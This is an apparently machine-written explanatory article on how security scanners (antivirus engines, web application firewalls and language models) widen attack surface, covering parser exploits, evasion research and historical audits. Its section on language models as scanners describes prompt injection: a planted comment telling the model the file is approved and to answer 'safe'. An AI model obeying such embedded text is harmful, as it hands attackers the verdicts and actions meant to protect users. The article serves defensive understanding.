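# Security scanners as attack surface: antivirus engines, web application firewalls and language models

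## What security scanners do and how they fail

A security scanner inspects untrusted input and decides whether to let it through, raise an alarm or clean it up. Antivirus engines do this for files. Web application firewalls (WAFs), which stand between the internet and a web application, do it for web requests. The target is the system behind the scanner that will use the input, such as the word processor that opens a document or the online shop that answers a request. Organisations put scanners in front of targets because targets have flaws, some not yet found or repaired, and because people open files they should not.

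A scanner has to read most input to judge it, and parsers do much of that reading. A parser is code that turns raw bytes into a structure, such as the files inside an archive or the fields of a web request. The target already has parsers, so adding a scanner adds a second set that strangers can send data to. An antivirus engine has a large set because it has to understand nearly all formats, while a word processor has to understand only a few.

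### An email attachment in an antivirus engine

Suppose a company receives an email with an attachment, invoice.zip, that contains a Windows program. The company's mail server uses ClamAV, an open-source engine from Cisco designed mainly to scan incoming email.

The mail server holds the message and passes it to the scanner. On a personal computer or file server, this interception usually happens later, when a program tries to open the file. On Linux, according to ClamAV's *On-Access Scanning*, the kernel (the core of the operating system) makes that program wait until the scanner returns a result, and the part of ClamAV that intercepts file access has to run with elevated permissions.

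Next the engine identifies the file's type. It checks the content because the sender may have given the file a misleading name. A Zip archive, for instance, normally begins with the letters PK. Some files fit more than one type, so ClamAV can check a small Zip file a second time to see whether to treat it as a Windows program.

The engine then opens the archive and finds a program that its author ran through a packer, a tool that compresses or disguises a program until it runs. To recover the original, the engine needs a matching unpacker. ClamAV's documentation lists about thirty archive and container formats that the engine can open and ten packers that it can undo. The engine repeats the process on whatever it extracts, because an archive may hold another archive. A tiny file can also expand into an enormous one, so the engine needs limits. According to the *clamd.conf* manual page for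 its scanning service, ClamAV by default goes 17 levels deep and stops at 10,000 files, 400 megabytes of data or two minutes. Exceeding the size or depth limits does not by itself raise an alarm unless an administrator changes another setting.

The engine compares what it has unpacked with its signatures, which are patterns that identify known malware, and applies more general tests for suspicious features. Some ClamAV signatures are small programs that the engine runs during the scan. These checks produce a verdict. By default, the ClamAV mail filter delivers a clean message and quarantines an infected one. Products for personal computers often delete or move an infected file, or try to disinfect it, which means restoring a program to the content it had before a virus altered it.

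The engine performs type recognition, unpacking and matching on bytes the attacker chose, and disinfection rewrites a file the attacker partly wrote. How much this matters depends on privilege, meaning what a process (a running program) may do on its machine. The SYSTEM account on Windows and the root account on Unix can do nearly everything. Microsoft Defender Antivirus, which comes with Windows, runs as SYSTEM because it has to inspect the whole machine. Microsoft acknowledges that researchers have found flaws in Defender's parsers that could let an attacker run code.

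In 2018 Microsoft split its antivirus product into two processes. The riskiest work, such as scanning untrusted input and opening archives, can now run in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits the damage if an attacker takes over the code inside it. Interception stays outside the sandbox because it needs full access to the machine. Disinfection also stays outside, because an attacker who controlled the sandbox could otherwise use the repair function to change programs on the disk. The split complicated the engineering, since every exchange between the two processes takes time and an antivirus product is involved in almost every file operation. According to Microsoft's current instructions, administrators still have to turn the sandbox on with a setting. When it is off, the privileged process scans the content itself.

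### A web request in a firewall

Suppose a visitor to an online shop types a fragment of SQL, the language applications use to query databases, into the search box. If the shop's code pastes that text straight into its own query, the database may run the visitor's fragment too. This is called SQL injection, and it is one of the attacks that web application firewalls are designed to block.

The request reaches the firewall first. ModSecurity, a widely used open-source firewall, can run inside the web server's process or on a separate proxy in front of the server, according to its *Reference Manual (v3.x)* (2022). Many firewalls start by checking the sender. In the workflow that Bod (2026) outlines, the firewall checks a request against lists of blocked addresses, temporary bans, rate limits and a reputation score before it looks at the content.

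Then the firewall parses the request into its address, headers, cookies, parameters and body, and decodes each part, because the same thing can be written in many ways. *Advanced Topic of the Week*, a tutorial from the security company LevelBlue, follows one attack through ModSecurity in a log from 2010. The attack used the SQL words "union select", which append the results of a second query, here for users' passwords, to those of the first. To disguise the words, the attacker mixed upper and lower case and put an encoded tab and a comment between them. ModSecurity decoded the tab, made all letters lower case, removed the comment and collapsed repeated spaces into one. This left "union ( select", which matched a rule that looks for "union" followed closely by "select".

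The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), a free collection of rules that many firewalls use as their baseline, gives a request points for each rule it matches. In CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, written for version 3, a match adds two to five points depending on its severity, and the firewall blocks the request once the total reaches a threshold. The CRS project recommends a threshold of five, so one critical match is enough to block a request, but a single less severe match is not. Operators who raise the threshold get fewer false alarms but let more attacks through.

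If the score stays low, the firewall forwards the request. ModSecurity does all its decoding on a copy, as LevelBlue explains, so the application receives the original, with its odd capitals and comments intact, and decodes it with its own parsers. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the application will interpret the request the same way the firewall did when scoring it.

Web application firewalls, too, parse, decode and match bytes that an attacker can control. A firewall inside the web server runs with the server's privileges. It inspects traffic after decryption, so customers' passwords and session data pass through it.

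### Takeover, bypass and loss of service

In a takeover, an attacker uses the inspected input to gain control of the scanner itself, usually by corrupting its memory. A program often stores its data beside information it needs to run, such as the location of the next instruction. A file's header may give the length of a picture as 1,000 bytes when the picture has 5,000. A parser that doesn't check the length reserves space for 1,000 bytes and copies in all 5,000. The extra bytes overwrite the neighbouring memory, which may include the location of the next instruction. If the attacker has planned the file well, the program then continues from a location the attacker chose. Many scanners were written in languages such as C and C++, which do not check such lengths automatically. The result can be severe when the parser has high privilege, as in the Symantec antivirus flaws that Ormandy, a researcher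 at Google, showed an attacker could trigger by sending an email that nobody had to open.

In a bypass, the scanner keeps working, but harmful input gets past it and still works on the target. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the attack itself is not disguised. A web form can be sent in several parts, separated by a marker that the request's header specifies. The header in this example specifies two markers. The first, "fake-boundary", is written in the ordinary way, and the second, "real-boundary", is split into "real-" and "boundary" under a standard that lets senders split long values. The firewall uses "fake-boundary", finds one harmless field and ignores the rest. The application joins the two pieces, uses "real-boundary" and finds the malicious script that follows. When a scanner and its target derive different structures from the same bytes,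 as they do here, the mismatch is called a parsing discrepancy.

The remaining failure is loss of service, when the scanner crashes, runs out of time or gives no verdict. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether the system will then let the input through (fail open) or hold it back (fail closed). By default, an Amazon cloud load balancer (the component that spreads requests over servers) fails closed when it gets no answer from the firewall, according to AWS's *Integrations for your Application Load Balancer*, and the visitor gets an error message. On 22 November 2020, Amazon's firewall had trouble inspecting requests in one European region, so some customers' sites risked returning errors. Amazon told those customers, in a notice preserved in IsDown's *Elevated WAF Error Rates* (2020), that they could switch to failing open. This would keep their sites working, but requests could go uninspected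 until the repair.

ClamAV fails open or closed depending on where it is used. When its mail filter hits an error, it temporarily refuses the message, and the sending server normally tries again. When its on-access scanner fails to scan a file, it lets the program open the file anyway, because refusing could disrupt the whole machine. Attackers can sometimes cause these failures with a file that takes very long to unpack or crashes the parser. If the scanner fails open, a file that crashes it and still works on the target will bypass it.

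### Why the scanner's privilege matters

A system's trusted computing base is the set of components whose failure would break the security of the whole system. The entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in terms of the protection mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. "Trusted" means that everything else depends on these components, whether or not they deserve trust, so engineers try to keep the set small enough to check.

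One way to keep it small is to follow the principle of least privilege, which is that a program should have only the privilege its job requires. In *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, a note on an early shared operating system, Saltzer (1973) took the principle from David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency.

An antivirus engine that opens archives as SYSTEM violates this principle. To work out what is inside a Zip file, the engine needs only some bytes, some memory and a way to return an answer, yet running as SYSTEM lets it change every file on the computer. Once the engine has that power, each of its unpackers belongs to the trusted computing base, including those for formats that nobody in the organisation uses. Stevens (2018), in *Windows Defender's Sandbox*, argues that a lot of code means many potential bugs, and that an exploitable bug in a highly privileged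 process is a high risk.

Vendors reply, fairly, that some of the work needs high privilege. Microsoft addresses most of the difficulty by splitting Defender so that only that work gets the privilege. The parser flaws remain, so an attacker who takes over the sandboxed part could presumably still make it report a harmful file as clean, but would need another flaw to reach the rest of the machine. Microsoft wrote in 2018 that it had seen no such attacks on Defender outside research.

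Whether a web application firewall is part of the trusted computing base depends on how people use it. If the application is sound, bypassing the firewall does no harm. But operators also use firewalls for "virtual patching", in which a rule blocks attacks on a known flaw until programmers repair the application. Until then, the site's security depends on the rule, so the firewall is part of the trusted computing base even though its code hasn't changed.

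### Language models as scanners

Scanners used machine learning before language models became common. Cloudflare, a large provider of web firewalls, offers a score that rates how likely each request is to be an attack. A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, can do a broader job. The operator gives it an email, a script or a proposed change to a program and asks, for example, whether it is malicious. Other software then acts on the answer. No one has to write a signature, and the answer can take into account what a piece of code appears to be for.

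Language models are vulnerable because the operator's question and the attacker's material reach them as one stream of text. Prompt injection is text inside the data given to a model that the model treats as an instruction. An attacker might put a comment in a script saying that the security team has already approved the file and that the correct answer is "safe". If the model complies and can only return a verdict, the attacker has bypassed the scanner. If it can also run commands, delete files or send messages, the attacker may be able to direct those actions, which is closer to a takeover. In memory corruption, too, data end up steering the program meant to examine them. But a programmer can repair a missing length check and test the repair, while a model has no single line of code that determines which sentences count as instructions.

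### What kinds of evidence there are

No single kind of evidence settles how often any of this happens. Theory can show whether a scanner could read every input correctly even if its programmers made no mistakes. Audits, in which researchers search a product's code for flaws, show what an attacker could have done but not whether anyone did it, and auditors tend to pick products where they expect to find flaws. The patch history of a single engine, ClamAV, gives a longer and less selective view of which parts keep failing, though it covers only flaws that somebody found. Break-ins, such as those through Barracuda's email gateways, show that attackers do use this route, but investigators can study only the ones that are discovered.

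Demonstrations against web application firewalls show that a particular trick worked on a particular version. Controlled experiments send the same inputs to many pairs of scanner and target, so they can measure how often the two interpret an input differently, at least in the configurations tested. Data from ordinary use are the only evidence of how many attacks scanners stop and how much legitimate work they interrupt. For language models, the evidence so far is mainly demonstrated attacks and tests on collections of malware. The question for both is which of the older failures return when the scanner is a model.

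## Theory: why a scanner cannot read every input correctly

Even a scanner with no bugs would misclassify some inputs. No procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. A scanner also has to predict what a different machine will do with the same bytes, often with too little information about that machine.

### Cohen's proof about virus detection

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, used the word "virus" for any program that infects others, which means altering them so that they carry a copy of the virus, possibly a changed one. He asked whether a detector could examine any program and always answer correctly whether it is a virus. His proof assumes that such a detector exists and derives a contradiction:

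1. Call the detector D. Given any program, D answers "virus" if the program would infect others and "not a virus" if it would not. It always finishes and is never wrong.
2. D is itself a program, so a programmer can put a copy of it inside another program. Call this other program CV, for "contradictory virus".
3. When CV runs, it first uses D to examine CV. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program.
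4. Suppose D answers "virus". Then CV never infects anything, so it is not a virus and D is wrong.
5. Suppose D answers "not a virus". Then CV infects other programs, so it is a virus and D is wrong again.
6. D has no other answer to give, so a detector that is never wrong cannot exist.

A detector that watches what programs do, instead of examining their code, faces the same problem. Cohen's example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by his definition, but it does this only when given particular input. To know in advance which inputs will cause this, a detector would have to solve the original problem.

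Cohen used a similar trick to show that no program can always tell whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. He imagined two versions of a virus that each run a comparison program to check whether they behave alike. If the program reports that they do, one version prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If it reports that they don't, neither prints anything, so they behave alike. A scanner therefore cannot always recognise a rewritten virus as one it already knows.

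The result rules out only a detector that never misses a virus and never raises a false alarm. A detector that calls every program a virus misses none, but it raises a false alarm on every harmless program. The result also gives no error rate for the programs that people actually send each other. CV is a contrived program, and a scanner that wrongly blocked it would do little harm.

Cohen's more practical point is that although a scanner can detect any particular virus, an attacker can also evade any particular scanner. The virus in his paper begins with the line "1234567", so a scanner can find it by checking the first line. An attacker who knows about the check can change the line to "123456". Cohen suggested accepting some errors and raising an alarm when the frequency of a normally rare action exceeds a threshold. But he saw that an attacker who learns the threshold can design a virus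 to stay below it.

### Two readings of the same packets

Cohen also observed that information has meaning only in its interpretation. A scanner can therefore misjudge an input when the system it protects interprets that input differently. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, studied this problem in network intrusion detection systems, which scan copies of network traffic and raise an alarm when they recognise an attack.

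Data crosses a network in packets, and machines along the way can cut a packet into smaller fragments. Each fragment carries a number that gives its position in the packet. The receiver uses these numbers to rebuild the packet, and the detection system has to rebuild the same packet from its own copies of the fragments.

Ptacek and Newsham described two ways to make the results differ. In an insertion attack, the detection system accepts a packet that the target does not, and the extra data disguise the attack. For instance, each packet carries a counter that every router on its path lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. If the detection system is closer to the attacker than the target is, the attacker can set the counter so that a packet reaches the detection system but not the target. In an evasion attack, the target accepts a packet that the detection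 system rejects, so the system misses part of the attack. A stricter detection system is less open to insertion but more open to evasion, and only a system that handles packets exactly as its target does avoids both.

Overlapping fragments show how hard that is. All of Ptacek and Newsham's tests imitated one well-known attack, the web request "GET /cgi-bin/phf?", which calls a script with a security flaw. In one test they sent fragments that spelled "SNI /cgi-bin/phf?", which is not a valid request. Another fragment overlapped these and had "GET" in the place of "SNI". The receiver then had two versions of the same three letters and had to choose one. Operating systems of the time chose differently:

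| Operating system | Version it keeps | What the web server receives |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4BSD, Linux, HP-UX 9.01, Irix 5.3 | The newer | GET /cgi-bin/phf? (the attack) |
| Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.6 | The older | SNI /cgi-bin/phf? (meaningless) |

The detection system cannot determine from the fragments which version the target will keep. If it always keeps the older one, it misses this attack on a Linux machine. If it always keeps the newer one, it raises a false alarm when the target runs Windows NT, and an attacker can fool it by sending "GET" first and "SNI" second. To handle every case correctly, it would have to know the operating system of every machine it protects.

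Ptacek and Newsham tested four commercial products against a target running FreeBSD, a descendant of 4.4BSD. Seven of their tests used fragments, from simple splitting to the overlap above, and the target rebuilt the attack correctly in all seven. None of the products raised an alarm in any of these tests, although the overlap test could not be run on one of them, NetRanger. An attacker could therefore evade all four by splitting every packet into fragments, without using the overlap trick. In other tests, RealSecure was too lax and accepted all three kinds of invalid packet that the target rejected. SessionWall-3 rejected all three, but it was too strict in another test, where it ignored data that the target accepted in the packet that opens a connection.

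These were early products, and one of the four was a test version of a general monitoring engine. Vendors could fix the failure on simple fragments by adding the missing code. The problems with overlaps and counters are harder to fix because a system that only monitors traffic lacks the information it needs. A scanner in the traffic's path can use normalization, which means rebuilding each packet and forwarding its own version, so the target never receives the conflicting fragments. The argument therefore applies most strongly to scanners that inspect a copy and let the original through, as ModSecurity does with web requests.

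A system that only listens also fails open, because traffic continues when it crashes. Attackers can crash it by overloading it, since it has to imitate every machine it watches and so does more work than any one of them. Some of the products could also block an address automatically after an attack. Ptacek and Newsham pointed out that an attacker could use this to harm the network without taking over the product, by forging attacks that seemed to come from the servers the network uses to look up internet names. The product would then cut the network off from those servers.

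### When someone can check that two parsers agree

The safest course would be to prove in advance that the scanner's parser and the target's parser agree. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) examined when this is possible, using an approach now known as language-theoretic security. The paper treated each input format as a language, the set of all inputs the format permits, which is defined by a set of rules called a grammar. Theorists rank languages by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them, and this ranking determines whether a general procedure can compare two grammars.

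Regular languages are the simplest class. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise them, and they include many formats with fixed-length fields. A program can easily check whether two such machines accept the same inputs. If one has 50 states and the other has 40, together they have at most 2,000 combinations of states. The program can work out which combinations some input can produce and check whether one machine accepts in any of them while the other rejects.

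Formats that allow nesting, such as brackets within brackets, need a machine with a stack, a memory that tracks what has been opened and not yet closed. If the machine never has more than one possible next step, the language is deterministic context-free. The combinations are now unlimited, but a 1997 proof showed that a procedure for comparing two such languages still exists. According to Sassaman and colleagues, the databases PostgreSQL, SQLite and MySQL use grammars of this class for their queries.

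The guarantee no longer holds once the machine may have to guess between several next steps. The standard argument uses a complete log of a computer program's run, from the first step to the last. For any program, a machine that can guess can be built to accept every text except a correct log of that program's run, because it can guess where a text goes wrong and check only that place. If the program never finishes, no correct log exists, so the machine accepts every possible text. A procedure that could always tell whether two grammars define the same language could therefore tell whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, using a self-referring argument much like the one Cohen later used.

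Many formats that scanners handle are more complex still. In a web request, one header can state the length of the body, so its value determines where the body ends. Sassaman and colleagues put formats with such length fields above the context-free languages. A length field of fixed size does allow only a limited number of inputs, so a comparison is possible in principle, but there are usually far too many cases to check. PDF files can even contain JavaScript programs.

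Even proving that two parsers accept the same inputs would not be enough for a scanner, because the parsers might still derive different structures from those inputs. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, gives an example from the certificates that prove a website's identity. The owner of badguy.com asks an authority for a certificate in the name "www.bank.com", followed by a zero byte and ".badguy.com". The authority reads the whole name, sees that it ends in badguy.com and signs the certificate. But some browsers treated the zero byte as the end of the name, so they accepted the certificate as proof that they had reached www.bank.com.

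These results rule out a general method that works for every pair of parsers. It may still be possible to prove that a particular pair agrees, and this is easy if the scanner and target use the same parser. Dejector, a filter against SQL injection, uses PostgreSQL's own grammar for this reason, but as a result it works with only one version of the database. A scanner that shares the target's parser also shares its flaws, so a file that can take over the target may be able to take over the scanner too.

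Sassaman and colleagues recommend simpler formats and criticise the old internet engineering rule that programs should be liberal in what they accept. The rule helps different programs communicate, but it also lets their parsers diverge. The theory cannot show how much parsers differ in practice, so researchers have to measure this by experiment.

Sassaman and colleagues also argue that an intrusion detection system is not a viable way to protect a weak target, because it has to parse input the same way the target does and can add exploitable bugs of its own. This goes further than their theory supports, since a scanner that matches its target imperfectly may still stop many attacks. But they are right that a scanner can add exploitable bugs, and these matter most when other parts of the system depend on the scanner.

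### Anderson's conditions

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out what such a component must be like. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it feared that one of them might write a program to seize control of it. Anderson's report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three conditions:

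- It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can change it can turn off the checks.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the checks, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two conditions themselves.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson equates this with being able to prove it correct.

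Anderson applied the conditions to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but most of the operating system ran with this check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf, which violated the second condition. Treating the whole operating system as the checking mechanism did not help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into it several times, so it was not tamper-proof.

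An antivirus engine is not tamper-proof, because a file that corrupts a parser's memory can change the program scanning it. A sandbox only limits the damage. The engine also doesn't fully check every file. ClamAV stops at its limits on size and depth, and it lets programs open files that its on-access scanner failed to scan.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. One obstacle is size, because an engine that opens dozens of formats needs a great deal of code. Another is that nobody has a complete definition of a harmful file, whereas a reference monitor looks up a permission in a list, so its designers can state exactly what a correct answer is. Cohen's proof shows that even a precise definition may leave a question that no program can always answer. Engineers might prove that a parser never writes outside its own memory, but they cannot prove that every verdict is right. Testing cannot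 prove this either because, as Anderson noted, a team of testers that finds no flaws has not shown that a system is secure.

An antivirus engine does not have to be a reference monitor. If it runs with little privilege and adds an extra check to a system that is secure without it, failing to meet a reference monitor's requirements does limited damage. But an engine that runs as SYSTEM is part of the trusted computing base, so it has to be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

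### When a scanner is worth having

A scanner stops some attacks and makes others possible, so an operator has to compare the two. The quantities below are averages over all the attacks the operator expects. Let p_t be the chance that an attack harms the target when there is no scanner, and L_t the loss if it does. Let d be the share of those successful attacks that the scanner would stop. Let p_s be the chance that an attack takes over the scanner, and L_s the resulting loss.

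Without a scanner, the expected loss per attack is p_t · L_t. With one, the attacks that still get through cost (1 − d) · p_t · L_t, and takeovers add p_s · L_s. The scanner therefore reduces the expected loss if

d · p_t · L_t > p_s · L_s

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 per cent of attacks would harm the unprotected target (p_t = 0.10), each causing a loss of 1. The scanner stops 60 per cent of these (d = 0.6), but 1 per cent of all attacks take over the scanner itself (p_s = 0.01). Without the scanner, the expected loss per attack is 0.10. With it, the expected loss falls to 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 if a takeover causes five times the loss of harm to the target (L_s = 5), but rises to 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14 if it causes ten times the loss (L_s = 10). The scanner makes no difference to the expected loss when L_s = 6.

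A takeover of the scanner can easily do more harm than the scanner was meant to prevent. An attack on a word processor may affect one person's files, while a takeover of the scanner on a mail server may expose everyone's messages. If a sandbox reduced L_s to 1 in the example, the expected loss would fall to 0.05, even though the parsers would be as faulty as before.

The inequality leaves out false alarms, outages and the cost of running the scanner. It also treats d as fixed, although attackers who can buy or download the same scanner can lower it by testing a file and changing it until it passes. A value of d estimated from last year's malware may therefore be too high for next year's. In the example with L_s = 5, the scanner increases the expected loss once d falls below 0.5, and at d = 0.4 the expected loss is 0.11.

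Attackers who want something valuable have the most reason to run such tests, so a scanner may stop most attacks and still miss the most damaging ones. Defenders can make testing harder. Cohen proposed changing the thresholds so that attackers cannot easily learn them, and using a variety of defences so that one virus does not defeat them all.

Theorems about the worst case do not rule out a scanner that detects most malware in practice. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), Evans writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends aiming for solutions that work well in practice. A scanner can have a d of 0.99 against the malware that people actually meet, even though some program fools every detector, since many attackers send the same file to thousands of people and do not adapt it to each scanner. Only data from ordinary use can show how high d is. But this defence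 of scanners concerns only the left side of the inequality. A scanner that catches nearly everything can still do more harm than good if a takeover is likely enough or damaging enough.

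## Code audits of antivirus engines

Between 2005 and 2017, researchers audited many vendors' antivirus engines for files that could take over the scanner, and repeatedly found them. These audits cannot give a value for p_s, the chance that an attack takes over the scanner, because auditors do not count attacks. But the audits do show how a takeover works and why the resulting loss, L_s, was often control of the whole machine.

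### Reading the machine code

Most vendors keep their source code secret, so an auditor has to work from the machine code. Wheeler and Mehta (2005) describe a method for this in *0wning Antivirus*. The auditor first finds the routines that the engine uses throughout to read files and reserve memory. The auditor then traces numbers from the scanned file into those routines, looking for any that determine how much memory the engine reserves or how many bytes it copies. After that, the auditor reconstructs the parser for each file format to find subtler mistakes.

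One common mistake found in code audits of antivirus engines can make an engine reserve too little memory for the data it reads. The engine reads a length from the file, adds 24 to leave some spare room, reserves that much memory and then reads in the original number of bytes. But a computer stores a number in a fixed number of bits, and when a sum no longer fits, it starts again from zero. If the largest number it could store were 255, a length of 250 plus 24 would make 274, which the computer would store as 18. The engine would then read 250 bytes into a space of 18. Real engines handle numbers up to about four billion, but the arithmetic works the same way.

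In another common mistake, the engine rejects any length above 64 but allows negative lengths, so −1 passes the check. If a later instruction treats the same bits as an unsigned number, the length becomes more than four billion.

Wheeler and Mehta described one memory-corruption flaw in each of four vendors' engines:

| Vendor | File that triggers the flaw | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Symantec | Program packed with UPX | Does not check an offset, so the attacker can point it to a false header elsewhere in memory |
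| McAfee | LHA archive | Does not properly check the length of a file's name and path |
| Trend Micro | ARJ archive | Does not properly check the length of a file name, in code that runs in the kernel |
| F-Secure | ARJ archive | Does not properly check the length of a file name |

McAfee had a signature for malformed LHA archives, but an archive that was also a valid Windows program still triggered the flaw. A file that fits two formats can thus get past a check that looks for only one.

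The trade magazine Virus Bulletin accepted in its *Black Hat round-up* (2005) that the pair had shown remote attacks on a range of products, but thought the vendors had more than likely already patched the holes. Even if they had, similar flaws kept turning up. According to eWeek's *Anti-virus Software*, Wheeler kept a list of memory overflows that an attacker could trigger remotely in products from Symantec, Panda, Kaspersky and Sophos.

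### Fuzzing

Reading machine code is slow and takes much more skill than fuzzing, which means giving a program large numbers of damaged inputs and watching for crashes. *Attacking Antivirus* (Xue, 2008) explains that fuzzing suits antivirus engines well because an engine will scan a whole folder of test files by itself, whereas someone fuzzing a web browser has to restart it again and again.

Xue's method needs valid samples of each format, a large disk and a debugger to catch crashes. A short script copies the samples and replaces a few bytes at a time with values that often cause errors, such as the largest number that fits in a field. If the format includes a checksum, as Zip and RAR do, the script also has to correct it, or the engine may reject the file before reaching the code under test. The tester runs the scan overnight, then examines each crash to see whether an attacker could exploit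 it.

Xue discovered several flaws in popular antivirus products, most of them by fuzzing. In one example from the paper, a small ARJ archive made ESET's NOD32 write a 4-gigabyte temporary file, because engines often reserve the full amount of disk space stated in an archive. This is a nuisance on a home computer but could stop mail for every user of a mail server.

Xue also counted 165 antivirus flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database. The yearly number rose from 9 in 2004 to 60 in 2007, possibly only because more people were looking. The total also includes flaws in management interfaces, browser add-ons and file permissions, so it overstates the number of dangerous parser flaws.

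In the broadest audit, *Breaking Antivirus Software*, Koret (2014) tested about 19 engines and found flaws in 16. Koret began in the summer of 2013, working in spare time, and ran one of the fuzzing experiments on at most ten machines. Most tests used the scanners' Linux versions, because a vendor's core engine is usually the same on every operating system. The test files were ClamAV's test collection, packed programs and files in a few other formats.

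The fuzzing found overflows in F-Prot's unpackers for four packers and in AVG's code for two archive formats. Other flaws did not involve parsing. Dr.Web downloaded its updates over an unencrypted connection and verified them only with a CRC32, a checksum that detects accidental damage but that anyone can compute. An attacker on the same network could therefore replace part of the engine with their own program. Koret's figure of 16 also includes flaws that only someone already using the machine could exploit, so a file could not necessarily take over all 16 engines.

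Koret also tested decompression bombs, a technique then more than ten years old. An 8-gigabyte file of zeros compresses to less than 10 megabytes, and seven engines had trouble with such a file in at least one archive format, though some finished within about a minute. Most products fail open, letting a user open a file while the scanner is still busy with others. An attacker could therefore send the compressed file first and the malware straight after it, so that the user can open the malware before it is scanned.

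### Code that few customers need

Many of the flaws were in code for formats that hardly anyone used. *Sophail*, Ormandy's 2011 paper on Sophos's engine, listed unpackers for packers dating back as far as 1989. The unpackers often handled only one old version of a packer, and Ormandy sometimes had to try dozens of versions to find one whose output the engine could unpack. An attacker could avoid detection by using another version.

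A year later, Ormandy's second paper, *Sophail*, described a flaw in the code that Sophos used to decrypt PDF files. Older encrypted PDFs use a 5-byte key, while newer ones can specify a longer key. Sophos's engine read the key length from the document but always reserved 5 bytes, so any longer key overwrote the neighbouring memory. Even a harmless PDF with a longer key would have triggered the overflow, so basic testing should have caught it. The engine could not prompt users for a password, so it could only decrypt documents whose password was empty. Ormandy doubted that the code had ever successfully decrypted a PDF.

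Ormandy nevertheless built a working attack on it for the Mac that gave an attacker root access as soon as an email arrived. At first the attack froze the computer, because Sophos's kernel component held up every file operation until the scanner responded, and the scanner stopped responding once Ormandy controlled it. The attack therefore had to turn off on-access scanning as well.

Kaspersky's engine had a similar flaw in its unpacker for Thinstall, a tool for packaging applications. Ormandy (2015) found it by fuzzing and used it to run code as SYSTEM. Koret had already crashed BitDefender's engine by changing one byte in a Thinstall file.

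In the earlier inequality, an unpacker for an old format that few attackers still use adds almost nothing to d, the share of attacks that the scanner stops. But it can add as much to p_s as any other unpacker, since the attacker chooses which format to send. Koret advised vendors to remove such code or at least turn it off by default. Vendors have commercial reasons to keep it, because customers ask for support as soon as an attack appears in a new format and may change vendors if it takes too long. Koret also urged vendors to ignore testing companies that expect products to detect malware from decades ago.

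### Engines that run the file

An unpacker works only for packers that the vendor knows. For others, an engine can use an emulator, which imitates a processor and runs the start of a suspicious program so that the program unpacks itself. According to Ormandy, Sophos's emulator stopped after about 500 steps, so malware could evade it by doing nothing until then. The engine also ran JavaScript, the language of scripts in web pages and some PDFs, with an interpreter built on an abandoned open-source project.

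Ormandy (2015), in *Do we understand the risk vs. benefit trade-offs of security software?*, analysed a flaw in ESET's use of emulation. One of ESET's signatures ran a suspicious program for up to 80,000 steps and tracked its stack, the part of memory where a program keeps temporary values. The signature kept its own copy of the stack, with room for ten values, and recorded the current position in it. When the program added or removed a value, the signature checked that the position was still within the ten, but it made no such check when the program moved the position by ordinary arithmetic. An attacker's program could therefore move the position far outside the copy, then add or remove values there, and so read and write the engine's own memory.

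The flaw affected every ESET product on Windows, Mac and Linux, and gave an attacker SYSTEM or root privileges. Finding it and building the attack took a few days. ESET replied that the flaw was in a scanner for one malware family and that the core emulation engine was unaffected. The correction was fair, but all ESET's customers ran that scanner, so a flaw in a small amount of code put all of them at risk.

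FireEye sold appliances that received a copy of a company's network traffic and scanned the files in it. When an appliance found a Java program, it used JODE, an open-source tool that turns compiled Java back into readable source code. Malware authors often scramble the text in their programs, and JODE could unscramble it by running the program's own unscrambling routine. Ormandy (2015) and Natalie Silvanovich, both of Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, wrote a Java program that appeared to contain such a routine. The appliance ran the routine, including the commands they had put in it. They then used another flaw to gain root access.

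This takeover did not involve memory corruption, so writing JODE, the Java analysis tool, in a memory-safe language would not have prevented it. The tool ran part of the suspect file by design, without adequately confining it. The appliance had access to employees' email, passwords and downloads. An attacker needed only to send an email across the monitored network, and the recipient did not have to read it. According to the announcement of the 2015 HITB GSEC talk *Playing with Fire*, another team had also taken full control of FireEye's system by sending a malicious file over the network.

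### Protections that scanners turned off

Operating systems and compilers have protections that make memory corruption harder to exploit. Some load code at unpredictable addresses, so that an attacker who can redirect a program does not know where to send it. Others place a secret value beside the stored address that a function returns to, so that an overflow overwrites the secret value first and the program can stop. Kaspersky had built its engine without this secret value, although Microsoft's compiler had included it by default for years. Ormandy wrote that some of the most serious flaws in the engine were "simply too easy to exploit".

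Sophos's product also weakened other programs. Its Buffer Overflow Protection System, which was meant to make old versions of Windows harder to attack, loaded Sophos code into almost every program on the computer, always at the same address. The feature did nothing useful on newer versions of Windows, but it still loaded the code, which gave attackers a fixed address that those versions were designed to prevent. *Sophos Antivirus contains multiple vulnerabilities* (CERT Coordination Center, 2012) lists this among eight problems, along with another Sophos component that effectively disabled a protection in Internet Explorer.

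A product manager told Ormandy that Sophos had left out address randomization "for performance reasons". Sophos later said this was a misunderstanding and not its security team's position. Koret found that Panda, BKAV, Kingsoft and Comodo made the same mistake by loading code at fixed addresses into programs across the whole system.

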